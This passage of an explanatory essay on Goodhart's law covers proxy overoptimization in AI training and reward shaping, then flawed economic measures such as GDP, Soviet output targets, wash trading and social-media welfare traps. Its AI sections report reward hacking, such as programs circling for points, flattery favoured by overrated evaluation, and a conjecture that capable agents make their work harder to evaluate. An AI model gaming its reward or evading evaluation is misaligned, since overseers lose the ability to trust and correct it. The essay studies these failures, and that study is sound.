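The model's assumptions that evaluation is incomplete and effort is limited are hard to dispute, but real training need not produce an agent that maximises anything exactly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that trained systems do not satisfy their learning objective, and that the result depends on factors such as the starting point and when training stops. A real agent may therefore neglect unmeasured qualities more or less than the model predicts. Wang and Huang propose tests, including one that gives the same AI model more tools and checks whether it performs worse on qualities that nobody evaluates, but they report no experiments.

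They also propose an index for predicting which qualities an agent will favour: the ratio of each quality's reward to its true importance. For instance, it predicts flattery when the evaluation overrates how pleased users feel. The index can mislead when several qualities are overrated, because an agent may neglect a slightly overrated quality for one that is overrated by far more.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, so more capability could leave the designer worse off. They acknowledge that they have not proved this. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* could not have detected such behaviour, because the models of 2022 were too weak to use adversarial strategies.

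### How often does aiming help first and then hurt?

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues had already measured how often this happens in small simulations. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect reward. The program's total reward is a summed payoff, in which the reward for each action is multiplied by how often the program takes it, and later rewards count for less. The researchers generated many small worlds, such as grids with exits and cliffs. For each world, they drew a true reward at random and ten proxies at varying distances from it, then trained programs on the proxies under increasing pressure.

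Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. In the rest, the true reward was at least as high under full pressure on the proxy as at any earlier stage. These percentages depend on the mix of worlds and proxies, so they can't be used to predict how often a workplace target or a commercial AI system will fail. The experiments still show that a drop is common even when nobody has designed the proxy to be exploitable.

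The explanation is geometric. Suppose an adviser can hold up to ten sessions. A long session is worth 2, but her employer records it as 1. A short session is worth 1, but her employer records it as 2. Starting with an empty diary, she raises the recorded total as steeply as possible by adding two short sessions for every long one, and the true total rises too. When the diary is full, it holds on average 3⅓ long sessions and 6⅔ short ones, for a recorded total of 16.7 and a true total of 13.3. She can then raise the recorded total only by replacing long sessions with short ones. By the time all ten sessions are short, the recorded total has risen to 20 and the true total has fallen to 10.

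In reinforcement learning, the possible combinations of action frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward defines a direction through it. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, a program that starts inside the solid and optimizes the proxy improves on both at first. When it reaches a face, it has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward. The program may reach many faces, and each change of direction brings the same risk. The risk is smaller when the proxy is closer to the true reward.

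Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The trainer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and truth, and stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. For the adviser, the angle is about 37 degrees and the steepest rate is 2.24, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. Replacing long sessions with short ones gains only 0.71 per unit of distance, so under the rule she stops as soon as the diary is full, at a true total of 13.3.

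In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against the worst case. If the adviser's record had been correct all along, the rule would have stopped her at 16.7 when she could have reached 20. The guarantee disappears if the trainer sets θ too low, and nobody can be sure of θ without knowing something about the true reward.

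*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of AI models for legal reasoning, describes a simpler warning sign, the correlation between proxy and true reward over a recent stretch of training. A correlation near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards zero or below suggests trouble. In the ten-hour model, the correlation would turn negative as soon as sessions fell below an hour. But the employer would face the same difficulty as before, because calculating the correlation requires finding out what the sessions were really worth.

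### When a flawed proxy beats none

A drop from the peak does not necessarily leave people worse off than before. The adviser with ten short sessions still produces a true total of 10, while an adviser with no sessions produces nothing. Whether a proxy does harm depends on what the result is compared with, and the philosopher Sven Neth states two of the possible comparisons precisely.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* builds on a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the state of the world has several features, such as the well-being of different people, and the proxy measures only some of them. Resources are limited, and every feature uses some. Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level, because as long as one is above its minimum, someone can lower it and use the freed resources to raise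 a measured feature. When an evaluator leaves people out of a welfare total, their well-being is an unmeasured feature.

This outcome isn't necessarily bad, since the unmeasured features may hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition, compactness, to identify the harmful cases. Neth objects that it establishes harm only if the unmeasured features can fall far enough, and that it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He offers two replacements:

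- *Minimal balance*: in every best attainable state, at least one unmeasured feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then always misses the first best.
- *Actual balance*: some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were.

His example has two features, x and y, whose sum is the true utility. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises x alone ends up with x = 4.25 and y = 0. If both features started at 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximising x is better than doing nothing even though it ignores y.

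Neth also accounts for the utility lost in finding out what really matters. In this example, maximising the proxy yields 2.4 less true utility than the best state, so if discovering and pursuing the true utility used up more than 2.4, it would be worse than using the proxy. His results show only where maximisation ends up, not how soon outcomes turn bad. He therefore favours stopping when true utility begins to fall, but concedes that people may not notice the fall in time or may mistake its cause.

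Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a related conclusion about highly capable AI. They compare an agent that maximises a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes with one that acts without any information about its surroundings or its designer's wishes. Under their conditions, the first agent brings about a catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable, while the second is safe but useless. Limiting the first agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. The proof assumes that the designer conveys too little information about what they want and that the objective stays fixed, whereas people can revise a failing measure.

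A physical limit on how far anyone can push the measure may have the same effect as limited capability. The caseworker began with four-hour sessions and a true total of 15. If no session can be shorter than half an hour and she maximizes the recorded total, the true total ends at about 16.6. It falls below 15 only if sessions can be shorter than about 27 minutes.

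## Value counted twice and activity that cancels out

A mill sells steel to a parts maker for 100. The parts maker sells the parts to a tractor factory for 150, and the factory sells a finished tractor for 200. The three sales add up to 450, which economists call *gross output*, but the chain's only final product is one tractor worth 200. The total includes the steel's value three times, in the prices of the steel, the parts, and the tractor.

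*Value added* avoids the repetition by crediting each firm only with what it adds to the materials it buys. If the mill buys no materials, the sum is

100 + (150 − 100) + (200 − 150) = 200

The prices of the steel and the parts each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only the price of the tractor. Mathematicians call this a *telescoping sum*.

Now suppose the tractor factory splits in two, and one half sells a half-built tractor to the other for 175.

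| Organisation | Sales | Gross output | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm does everything | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Three firms | 100 + 150 + 200 | 450 | 200 |
| Four firms | 100 + 150 + 175 + 200 | 625 | 200 |

Each row describes the same tractor and the same work. A minister could add 175 to gross output by ordering the split, and merging all the firms would make gross output fall as if production had dropped.

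Gross figures are useful to a planner who wants to know whether the parts makers will run short of steel, because the planner has to count all the steel, including what ends up inside tractors. But the total doesn't measure how much good the industry has done. GDP avoids double counting by adding up only value added, though it handles harm badly. Value added also differs from surplus, because it doesn't subtract what workers give up in time and effort.

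### Soviet output targets

Soviet planners relied heavily on gross output to judge factories, and the national figure added up the output every establishment reported at every stage of production. To add tractors to cloth, the planners needed prices. *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, a history of Soviet industry from 1928 to 1950, describes the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" that they used throughout the period. Some important targets were in physical units, but the unchanged prices were the common standard of value for both plans and results.

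A target for gross output gives managers a reason to use expensive materials. For example, a clothing factory might have to produce 8,000 roubles' worth of coats. Each coat needs 20 roubles' worth of work, and the manager can use cloth that costs either 30 or 60 roubles a coat.

| | Cheaper cloth | Dearer cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded value of a coat | 50 | 80 |
| Coats needed to meet the plan | 160 | 100 |
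| Cloth used | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| Value added | 3,200 | 2,000 |

Both choices meet the plan exactly. With the more expensive cloth, the factory uses up more of other people's output, does less work and clothes sixty fewer people. That could be worthwhile if the coats were much better, but the manager has a reason to choose the more expensive cloth even if the coats are no better.

Physical targets had similar effects. A target in tonnes rewarded heavy products, and one in tonne-kilometres encouraged transport managers to carry heavy goods over long distances. Soviet publications reported many such cases, but the problem persisted because planners needed some way to add unlike things together, and each way gave managers something to exploit.

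Gross output also rose, without any change in value added, when a product passed through more establishments that each reported their output. But double counting could also understate growth. Suppose the number of stages stays the same, factories learn to waste less metal, and sales of tractors rise from 200 to 300 while sales of steel and parts rise only from 250 to 275. Gross output rises by 28 per cent, although tractor output rises by 50 per cent. Soviet final products did grow faster than intermediate ones, so for a given number of stages double counting made growth look slower than it was.

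Valuing output at the old 1926/27 prices exaggerated growth, because the goods whose output grew fastest tended to be those that became relatively cheaper. A machine that cost 100 in 1926/27 would still add 100 to recorded output after mass production had cut its cost to 20. Western economists agreed that real growth could justify only part of the official growth rates. They attributed the exaggeration to the old prices, poor early coverage of small industry and hidden inflation as well as double counting, so its size doesn't show how much planners counted twice.

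*On Improving Industrial Management* (Kosygin, 1965), a reform decree from the head of the Soviet government, called for judging enterprises less by gross output and more by profitability, sales and quality. Although a sales target discourages a factory from making goods that nobody will buy, the sales in the tractor chain still add up to 450. Profit is a better measure because it subtracts the cost of materials, but it depends on how the planners set prices. If they allow every factory its costs plus 10 per cent, a factory makes a profit of 8 on a coat made from the more expensive cloth and only 5 on one made from the cheaper cloth.

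### Trades that lead back to the start

Total surplus doesn't have this problem, provided that the evaluator follows a good from its first seller to its last buyer. In the trade at the beginning, the seller's cost was 6 and the buyer's value 10. Suppose a dealer now buys the good for 7 and resells it for 9. There are two sales instead of one, and the sum of the prices, known as the trading volume, is 16. The three people's gains are

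(7 − 6) + (9 − 7) + (10 − 9) = 10 − 6 = 4

The surplus is the same as if the buyer and seller had traded directly. The dealer may well have earned his share, since without him they might never have met. But the second sale does not mean that the item benefited anyone twice as much.

In *wash trading*, the owner of an asset sells it to himself, for instance through a second account. Say he has a digital token worth 100 to him. He sells it to his second account for 100, sells it back, and repeats this until he has made 100 trades. The trading volume is 10,000, but he has the same token as before, and the surplus is 100 − 100 = 0. If he had traded at 1,000 each time, the volume would have been 100,000 and the surplus would still have been zero.

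He may hope that a busy market will attract real buyers, or the exchange may reward volume. Suppose the exchange charges a fee of 0.5 per trade but pays traders a bonus of 1 per trade to win customers from its rivals. He then earns 50 from his 100 trades. His gain is the exchange's loss, so the two cancel in the sum, and the true total falls by whatever it cost to process the trades. If his volume leads a stranger to overpay for the token, the stranger's loss is another transfer, and the token may end up with someone who values it less than its previous owner did.

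Wash trades are harder to find than invented trades because the transfers actually take place, just as the loans and deposits did in Goodhart's example of round-tripping. They give the false impression that two people agreed on a price. A cryptocurrency's public ledger shows which accounts traded but not who owns them, and one person can open many accounts.

An auditor who knows the owners would still flag honest dealers along with wash traders if she investigated everyone who traded heavily and ended the day with the holdings they started with. A dealer who buys from one customer in the morning and sells to another in the afternoon fits that description, but unlike wash trades, the dealer's trades move the asset from the first customer to the second.

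### A bicycle and a boat

A loop can raise a total even when nobody intends to deceive. In two early reinforcement learning experiments, programs found loops on their own that increased their reward.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. A program that earns no reward until it reaches a distant goal may take a very long time to learn, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice is called *reward shaping*, a name that comes from the psychology of animal training. B. F. Skinner taught a rat to push a lever by rewarding every movement toward it.

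The bicycle program got a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes the researchers' account that the program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the goal were far away, a bicycle on a circle with a radius of 20 metres would get 40 metres closer during half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other half. With a reward of 1 for every metre of progress, the program would receive 40 per lap while making no net progress.

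OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, but not directly for finishing the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. Their program instead circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

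Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the bicycle's problem on a 20-by-20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The program started in the top left corner and received a reward for reaching the bottom right, plus a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. In 50 runs of 100 attempts each, it got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it learned that it could collect the bonus forever.

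Rewards in this experiment lost 1 per cent of their value for each step of delay. A program one square from the goal could finish and collect the prize plus a final bonus of 1, or it could keep stepping back and forth and earn 1 on every second move, which is worth about 50 at that discount. If the prize had been less than about 49, stepping back and forth would therefore have been worth more than finishing.

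A similar bonus did less harm in a second test, where the program had to balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible. The program earned a small extra reward for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Because the aim was to keep going indefinitely, a program that repeated the same rewarded movements could still be doing the task. But a perfectly upright pole earned no bonus, so the program could earn more by letting the pole lean and correcting it than by following the best policy for the original task.

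### Charging for steps back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to reward progress without making loops pay. The designer gives each situation, or *state*, a number called its *potential*, written Φ (phi), which is higher for more promising states. It might be minus the distance to the goal. When the program moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

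F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to its ordinary reward. Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it arrives one step later.

Without discounting, γ = 1 and the bonus is just the change in potential. Over a journey through states s₀, s₁, and so on to sₙ, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, as the prices of steel and parts did. If the program ends in the state where it started, sₙ is the same as s₀ and its total bonus is zero.

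Klassen gives an example with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100. A designer who wants to encourage the program might add 3 for each move forward. Alternatively, the designer could set the potentials of the four positions at 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal's at 9, so that each move forward between positions adds 3 and each move back subtracts 3.

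| | No bonus | 3 for each move forward | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward and one back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten such loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, another loop always adds 1, so the program does best by never reaching the goal. The potential adds 9 to both the direct route and the route with loops, so the direct route is ahead by 20, as it is without any bonus.

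When rewards are discounted, the designer must include γ in the bonus formula. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the program moves from a potential of 0 to a potential of 3 and back. If the bonus were simply the change in potential, the program would receive 3 at once and lose 3 a step later, when a loss of 3 counts as only 2.7, so it would gain 0.3 on each loop. With γ in the formula, the first move earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the discounted loss of 2.7 on the way back cancels it.

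With discounting, the rewards around a loop don't always sum to zero. A program that leaves a state with a potential of −10 and returns to it in two steps earns 10 − 0.81 × 10 = 1.9. But the delay reduces a later bonus by the same amount. If the program then moves to a goal with a potential of 0, its bonus of 10 is discounted to 8.1, which brings the total to 10. It would also have earned 10 by going directly to the goal.

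The discounted bonuses over n steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The program can't change that amount, because it depends only on where the program started.

The theorem follows from this. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward if the program takes action a in state s and makes the best choices from then on. With the bonus, it becomes

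Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted is the same for every action available in s, so the best action stays the same. A *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each state, is therefore optimal with the bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. Klassen points out that the same subtraction applies to every policy, so a policy that earns 2 less than the best one without the bonus also earns 2 less with it.

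Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. With that knowledge, a simpler bonus can be safe. For example, rewarding every forward move does no harm on a one-way track with a single route, because the program can't go back and collect the same reward again. According to *Reward Shaping*, a chapter of online course notes, Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 with weaker assumptions about the environment.

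The theorem leaves the designer free to choose the potential. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid where the program moved in its chosen direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random one otherwise. They estimated that it would make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they gave a square 16 moves from the goal a potential of −16/0.8 = −20. In another experiment, the program had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. For a journey of about 40 steps, each flag raised the potential by 8. The program could gain that 8 only once per flag, whereas the boat could hit its three targets as often as they reappeared.

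### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee concerns the best policy, and a program may still take a long time to find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a potential has the same effect as initial guesses about how much each state is worth. A program that starts with those guesses and receives no bonus makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the bonus. Good guesses save time, but bad ones make the program explore in the wrong places. If training stops early, the program may end up with a worse policy than it would have learned without the bonus.

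More seriously, the theorem preserves whatever the original reward favours, including its faults. DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to a shaping reward that was not based on a potential. That is right if the original reward was for finishing the race and the targets were an extra. But the game awarded points only for the targets, and OpenAI's researchers had taken those points as their measure of success. If the points are the original reward, the program will still do best by circling in the lagoon, even with a perfectly constructed potential. A designer would first have to base the reward on finishing the race, and could then use a potential to guide the boat round the course. OpenAI's proposed remedies, such as learning from human players or from people's judgements of the program's behaviour, would supply this missing information about the goal.

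The theorem also requires that, without discounting, every run end in a state with the same potential. Otherwise, the program will be rewarded more for some endings than for others. *Tev* (2026), a method for training AI agents on long tasks, deliberately breaks this condition. Its potential measures progress through the task and reaches 1 exactly when the finished work passes an automatic check. An agent that fails keeps credit for how far it got, so training can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. An agent that undoes earlier progress loses the credit for it, so going in circles still earns nothing.

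With credit for partial progress, the agent may no longer prefer the policy with the best chance of success. Suppose one approach passes the check half the time and otherwise achieves nothing, while another always gets 70 per cent of the way but never passes. If only success counts, their average scores are 0.5 and 0. With partial credit, they are 0.5 and 0.7. Every successful run still scores higher than every failed one, as *Tev* requires, but an agent that maximises its average score will choose the approach that always fails. This may be an acceptable risk early in training, when an agent that never succeeds would otherwise have nothing to learn from.

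When several programs learn together, each one's best policy depends on what the others do. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the theorem to this case, showing that potential-based bonuses leave a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. The bonuses therefore can't create a new trap or remove an existing one. The students who stayed on TikTok because everyone else did were in something close to such an equilibrium, and no potential a designer could add would remove it. Since a potential works like a set of initial guesses, it might still influence which equilibrium the programs reach when a game has more than one.

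## Costs that fall outside the sum

GDP counts the steel in a tractor only once, but it leaves out the smoke from the steel mill. If the smoke dirties residents' clothes and they spend an extra 1 million a year at the laundry, GDP includes that 1 million, even though their clothes are no cleaner than they would have been without the mill.

### Defensive spending

Economists use the term *defensive spending* for money spent to prevent, repair or make up for a harm. Suppose a hailstorm breaks a car's windscreen, and a garage uses 500 worth of labour and glass to replace it. If the labour and glass would otherwise have gone into making a bicycle worth 500, GDP stays the same and the country has one bicycle fewer than it would have had. If they would otherwise have sat idle, GDP rises by 500 and the country is back where it was before the storm. GDP doesn't fall in either case, because it measures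 what a country produces without subtracting what it loses.

The repair itself may be well worth doing. The total goes wrong because it leaves out the damage that made the repair necessary.

Spending on security can add to GDP without reducing theft. Suppose a thief steals one bicycle a week from a rack of ten. Each owner buys a lock for 30, and the thief now takes whichever bicycle has the weakest lock. The owners' spending has added 300 to GDP, but the thief still steals one bicycle a week. A better lock helps its owner mainly by sending the thief to somebody else's bicycle.

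The effect of a cleanup on GDP also depends on who pays for it. If the mill hires a contractor for 1 million a year to clean up its soot, the cleaning counts as a cost of making steel. The contractor's value added rises by 1 million and the mill's falls by 1 million, so GDP does not change. If the town council hires the same contractor, the cleaning counts as a final service to the public, and GDP rises by 1 million.

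Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", in words that the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* quotes. William Nordhaus and James Tobin tried to work out how much difference the omissions made in "Is Growth Obsolete?" (1972). They started from American net national product, which is total output minus the wear on buildings and machines, and corrected it item by item. For 1965, in billions of dollars at 1958 prices, they got:

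| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net national product | 563.1 |
| Defence, police, commuting and other spending that is only a means to an end | −94.1 |
| Pollution, crowding and other drawbacks of city life | −34.6 |
| Leisure | +626.9 |
| Unpaid work, such as housework | +295.4 |
| Adjustments for capital | −115.6 |
| Measure of economic welfare | 1,241.1 |

Subtracting defensive spending gives the right answer for the windscreen. The corrected total falls by 500 if the country goes without a bicycle, and doesn't change if the labour and glass would have been idle. But the method works only for harms that somebody pays to undo. A neighbour who puts up with the noise from a bar spends nothing, so there is nothing to subtract. Nordhaus and Tobin therefore made a separate estimate of the drawbacks of city life, based on the higher pay people seem to need to live there.

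Nordhaus and Tobin's measure grew by 1.1 per cent a year per person between 1929 and 1965, compared with 1.7 per cent for net national product. On these figures, people's lives improved, but more slowly than official output grew. The result depends heavily on leisure and unpaid work, which make up about three quarters of the final total, while the two deductions for harm come to about a tenth. Nordhaus and Tobin's preferred version assumes that an hour of leisure was worth no more in 1965 than in 1929, and other assumptions give very different growth rates. It's also hard to say which spending counts as defensive. Heating protects people from cold and food protects them from hunger, so subtracting all such spending would leave little consumption.

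### From one number to thirty-one

Later reformers mostly gave up on a single corrected total. In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi reported to the French government. *Beyond GDP* (Rajendran, 2026) summarizes the report as a call for more emphasis on well-being, equity and sustainability. The commission recommended judging living standards by what households earn, consume and own instead of by production, and looking at how these are distributed. It wanted statisticians to cover unpaid work, health, education and people's own view of their lives, and to measure sustainability separately from present welfare. It pointed out that a driver would learn nothing useful from a gauge that combined the car's speed with the petrol left in the tank.

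The United Nations has taken the same approach. In May 2025, at the request of member states, the Secretary-General appointed a group of independent experts, the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), came out the following May and proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators to be used alongside GDP. The indicators cover present well-being, inequality and the natural, human and other capital that future well-being depends on, according to The Tribune's *UN panel urges countries to move beyond GDP*. The dashboard is still a proposal, and a timeline from the United Nations (2026) shows that on 29 June member states were discussing the scope of the negotiations that might follow.

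With a dashboard of separate indicators, statisticians don't have to put a dollar value on a forest. But a minister whose policy improves twenty indicators and worsens eleven still has to decide whether the trade-off is worth it, and that requires weighting the indicators, even if nobody writes the weights down.

### In defence of GDP

GDP was built to measure production, and it does that well enough for many purposes. A finance ministry forecasting tax receipts should include the laundry's extra business, because the laundry pays tax on its income just as the mill does. When the Secretary-General presented the dashboard, he likewise described GDP as narrow by design and objected to people using it for purposes its architects never intended (Daily Tribune, *Bring the GDP Dashboard's indicators to life*, 2026). GDP counts deforestation and overfishing, for example, because timber and fish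 are products.

GDP is also a better guide to welfare than its omissions might suggest. In "Beyond GDP?" (2016), Charles Jones and Peter Klenow compared countries using a measure that combines consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. They asked how much a random American's consumption would have to fall for that person to be no better off than a random person in another country. Across the 13 countries for which they had detailed data, the correlation between this measure and GDP per person was 0.98.

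For individual countries, though, income per person and welfare typically differed by about 35 per cent. France had 67 per cent of American income per person but 92 per cent of American welfare, because the French lived longer, had more leisure and were less unequal. South Africa had 16 per cent of American income but only 7 per cent of American welfare, largely because people there died much younger.

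The two findings are compatible because incomes varied so widely. Malawi, the poorest of the 13 countries, had little more than 1 per cent of American income, so an error of a third in either country's figure would hardly change the comparison. The same error would matter a great deal when comparing France with the United States, or judging whether a policy made one country better off. Jones and Klenow also left environmental damage out of their measure, so the high correlation doesn't show whether income reflects the harm from the smoke.

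### How to ask what a platform is worth

Total surplus is a closer measure of welfare than GDP, but it can also leave people out. In the experiment on TikTok and Instagram, students wanted to be paid to quit if others stayed, but on average would have paid to have everyone quit. The reliability of these answers depends on how the researchers obtained them.

The researchers used a method that made honest answers the best strategy. Suppose a student would need at least $50 to give up TikTok for four weeks. A computer has generated an offer, and her answers determine only whether she gets it, not how large it is. If she holds out for $80 and the offer is $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she claims that $30 would be enough and the offer is $40, she gives up something worth $50 to her for $40.

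The students accepted or refused a series of offers instead of naming a figure themselves. An accepted offer became the upper limit of the range in which their true figure could lie, a refused one became the lower limit, and the next offer was halfway between the two. The offers stopped once the range was $20 wide. The researchers used the midpoint, so they recorded $70 for a student whose range was $60 to $80. Everyone practised first on a ride-sharing app.

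Each user went through this three times. In the first round, the other students kept their accounts. In the second, the researchers would also ask all the other participating students to deactivate in return for payment. In the third, one randomly chosen student would decide whether to shut down everybody's accounts, and each user said what she would choose if selected. A user who preferred a shutdown then received offers of money to keep all the accounts open. If she turned down $20, the shutdown was worth more than $20 to her.

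The amounts below come from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the experiment. A minus sign means that students would pay to be rid of the platform.

| What the students were valuing | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Their account, if others keep theirs | $55 | $47 |
| Their account, if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
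| The platform on campus, users only | −$24 | −$6 |
| The platform on campus, users and non-users | −$43 | −$9 |

The last row covers students who don't use the platform, whom the usual calculation counts as zero because they get no consumer surplus from it. Yet 83 per cent of TikTok's non-users and 56 per cent of Instagram's would have given up money to have the platform shut down.

The Instagram figure for non-users is weak because the November 2023 version of the study included only 25 Instagram non-users. In the same version, non-users made up half of the final TikTok sample but only a third of the students who started the survey, since many users declined to take part. The −$43 therefore probably gives non-users too much weight, a problem that doesn't affect the −$24 for users.

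### How everyone can gain on paper and lose in fact

Such a trap can form among five students. Using a new platform is worth 2 to the first student and −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5 to the others. Anyone who stays off it loses 1 for every student who is on it, because she misses what they are talking about.

The first student joins because she enjoys it. The second now loses 1 by staying off and only 0.5 by joining, so she joins too. With two users, the third loses 2 by staying off and 1.5 by joining, and so on until all five are on the platform.

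| Users | Users' surpluses, added up | True total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | −6 |
| 4 | 9.5 | −6.5 |
| 5 | 14 | −6 |

Each user's surplus is their payoff from being on the platform minus their payoff from being the only one off it. With all five students on, the payoff from being the only one off would be −4, so the first student's surplus is 2 − (−4) = 6 and the fifth's is −3.5 − (−4) = 0.5. All five surpluses are positive, and they add up to 14. But the platform has made four of the students worse off than they were before it existed, and the five together have lost 6. The total surplus is 20 higher than this actual change because it includes, for each of the five students, the loss of 4 they avoid by not being left out. Like the cyclists who bought locks, four of the students have in effect joined to avoid a harm. The recorded total counts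 avoiding that harm as a benefit of the platform, even though the platform causes it.

Leaving one at a time doesn't help. If the fifth student quits, she loses 4 instead of 3.5, and the true total falls to −6.5. If all of them quit together, the total rises to zero, although the first student loses her gain of 2. A tax on use may therefore have mixed effects. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that a tax high enough to drive everyone off the platforms would have raised welfare in their sample, and that some smaller tax could help too. They add that a tax that drives away only some users helps non-users but makes the platform less valuable to those who stay.

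The example leaves out the experiment's finding that accounts were worth more to students when others kept theirs, as the fall from $55 to $39 shows. Other users therefore bring benefits as well as pressure. Platforms can add to the pressure deliberately. For instance, TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X blocks them from seeing full threads.

### How far to trust the amounts

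Rewarding honesty only works if people take the reward seriously. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) used a similar procedure for Instagram, in which one respondent in 100 had a chance of a real payment. With those odds, a careless answer that would cost a selected respondent $10 costs each respondent 10 cents on average. Bursztyn and colleagues selected only one student per university. When they checked whether people understood the design, 88 per cent correctly answered a question about how asking for more would affect their chance of payment. They also excluded anyone who failed an attention check or twice disagreed with the valuation implied by their own answers, but including these people didn't change the results.

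Another possible problem is that the first round had a floor at zero, while the third allowed negative values. Some students would have left without payment, and a few might have paid to leave. In the 2023 version, Bursztyn and colleagues tested the most extreme case by assigning a value of −$210 to everyone who asked for nothing. The average was still $45 for TikTok and $18 for Instagram, so the floor can't explain the change of sign.

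The third round is harder to interpret. Students showed that they wanted a shutdown by turning down money they didn't yet have, which may be easier than paying from their own pockets. They were also choosing on behalf of their whole university, so a student might prefer a shutdown because she thinks her friends spend too long on their phones. If her answer and her friends' answers both include the benefit to her friends, adding up the answers counts that benefit twice.

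One pattern in the answers makes this a real possibility. Students valued TikTok at $39 when the others were asked to leave, but at −$24 when everyone stayed. Taken literally, these answers mean that students would be $63 better off as one of a few users than as one of many. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students might enjoy being the only ones on campus who know the latest trends. Students may also have treated the third question partly as a vote on what was good for the campus.

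The comparison with maps apps helps to separate these explanations. Maps apps also lost value between the first round and the third, so a general dislike of phones or technology companies may explain part of the drop, but they lost significantly less than Instagram did. The researchers also asked users who wanted to live without a platform why they were still on it, and 76 per cent of these Instagram users and 40 per cent of the TikTok users mentioned the fear of missing out.

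Answers to a plain survey question were less consistent. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said that they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60 per cent had put a negative value on it in the experiment. For Instagram, 57 per cent preferred a world without it, but only 46 per cent had put a negative value on it. The survey question concerned the whole world and the experiment a single campus for four weeks, but the gaps are a reason not to rely on the exact shares. In the 2023 version, the median Instagram user valued the platform at $10, although the average was negative.

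The evidence of a trap is therefore fairly good for TikTok and weaker for Instagram, and all of it comes from American college students. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that arranges for people to take breaks from social media together, so they have a stake in the result. That is a reason for other teams to repeat the experiment, though it doesn't explain the students' answers.

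Similar traps may exist elsewhere. In a survey of American consumers, 44 per cent of those who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without any of them. Among people who didn't own such brands, the figure was 69 per cent. Respondents had no money at stake, so their answers are only suggestive.

### Taking each other's customers

New firms can similarly reduce the total by taking sales from existing firms. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that a market open to everyone may attract too many firms, even though each entrant expects to at least cover its costs.

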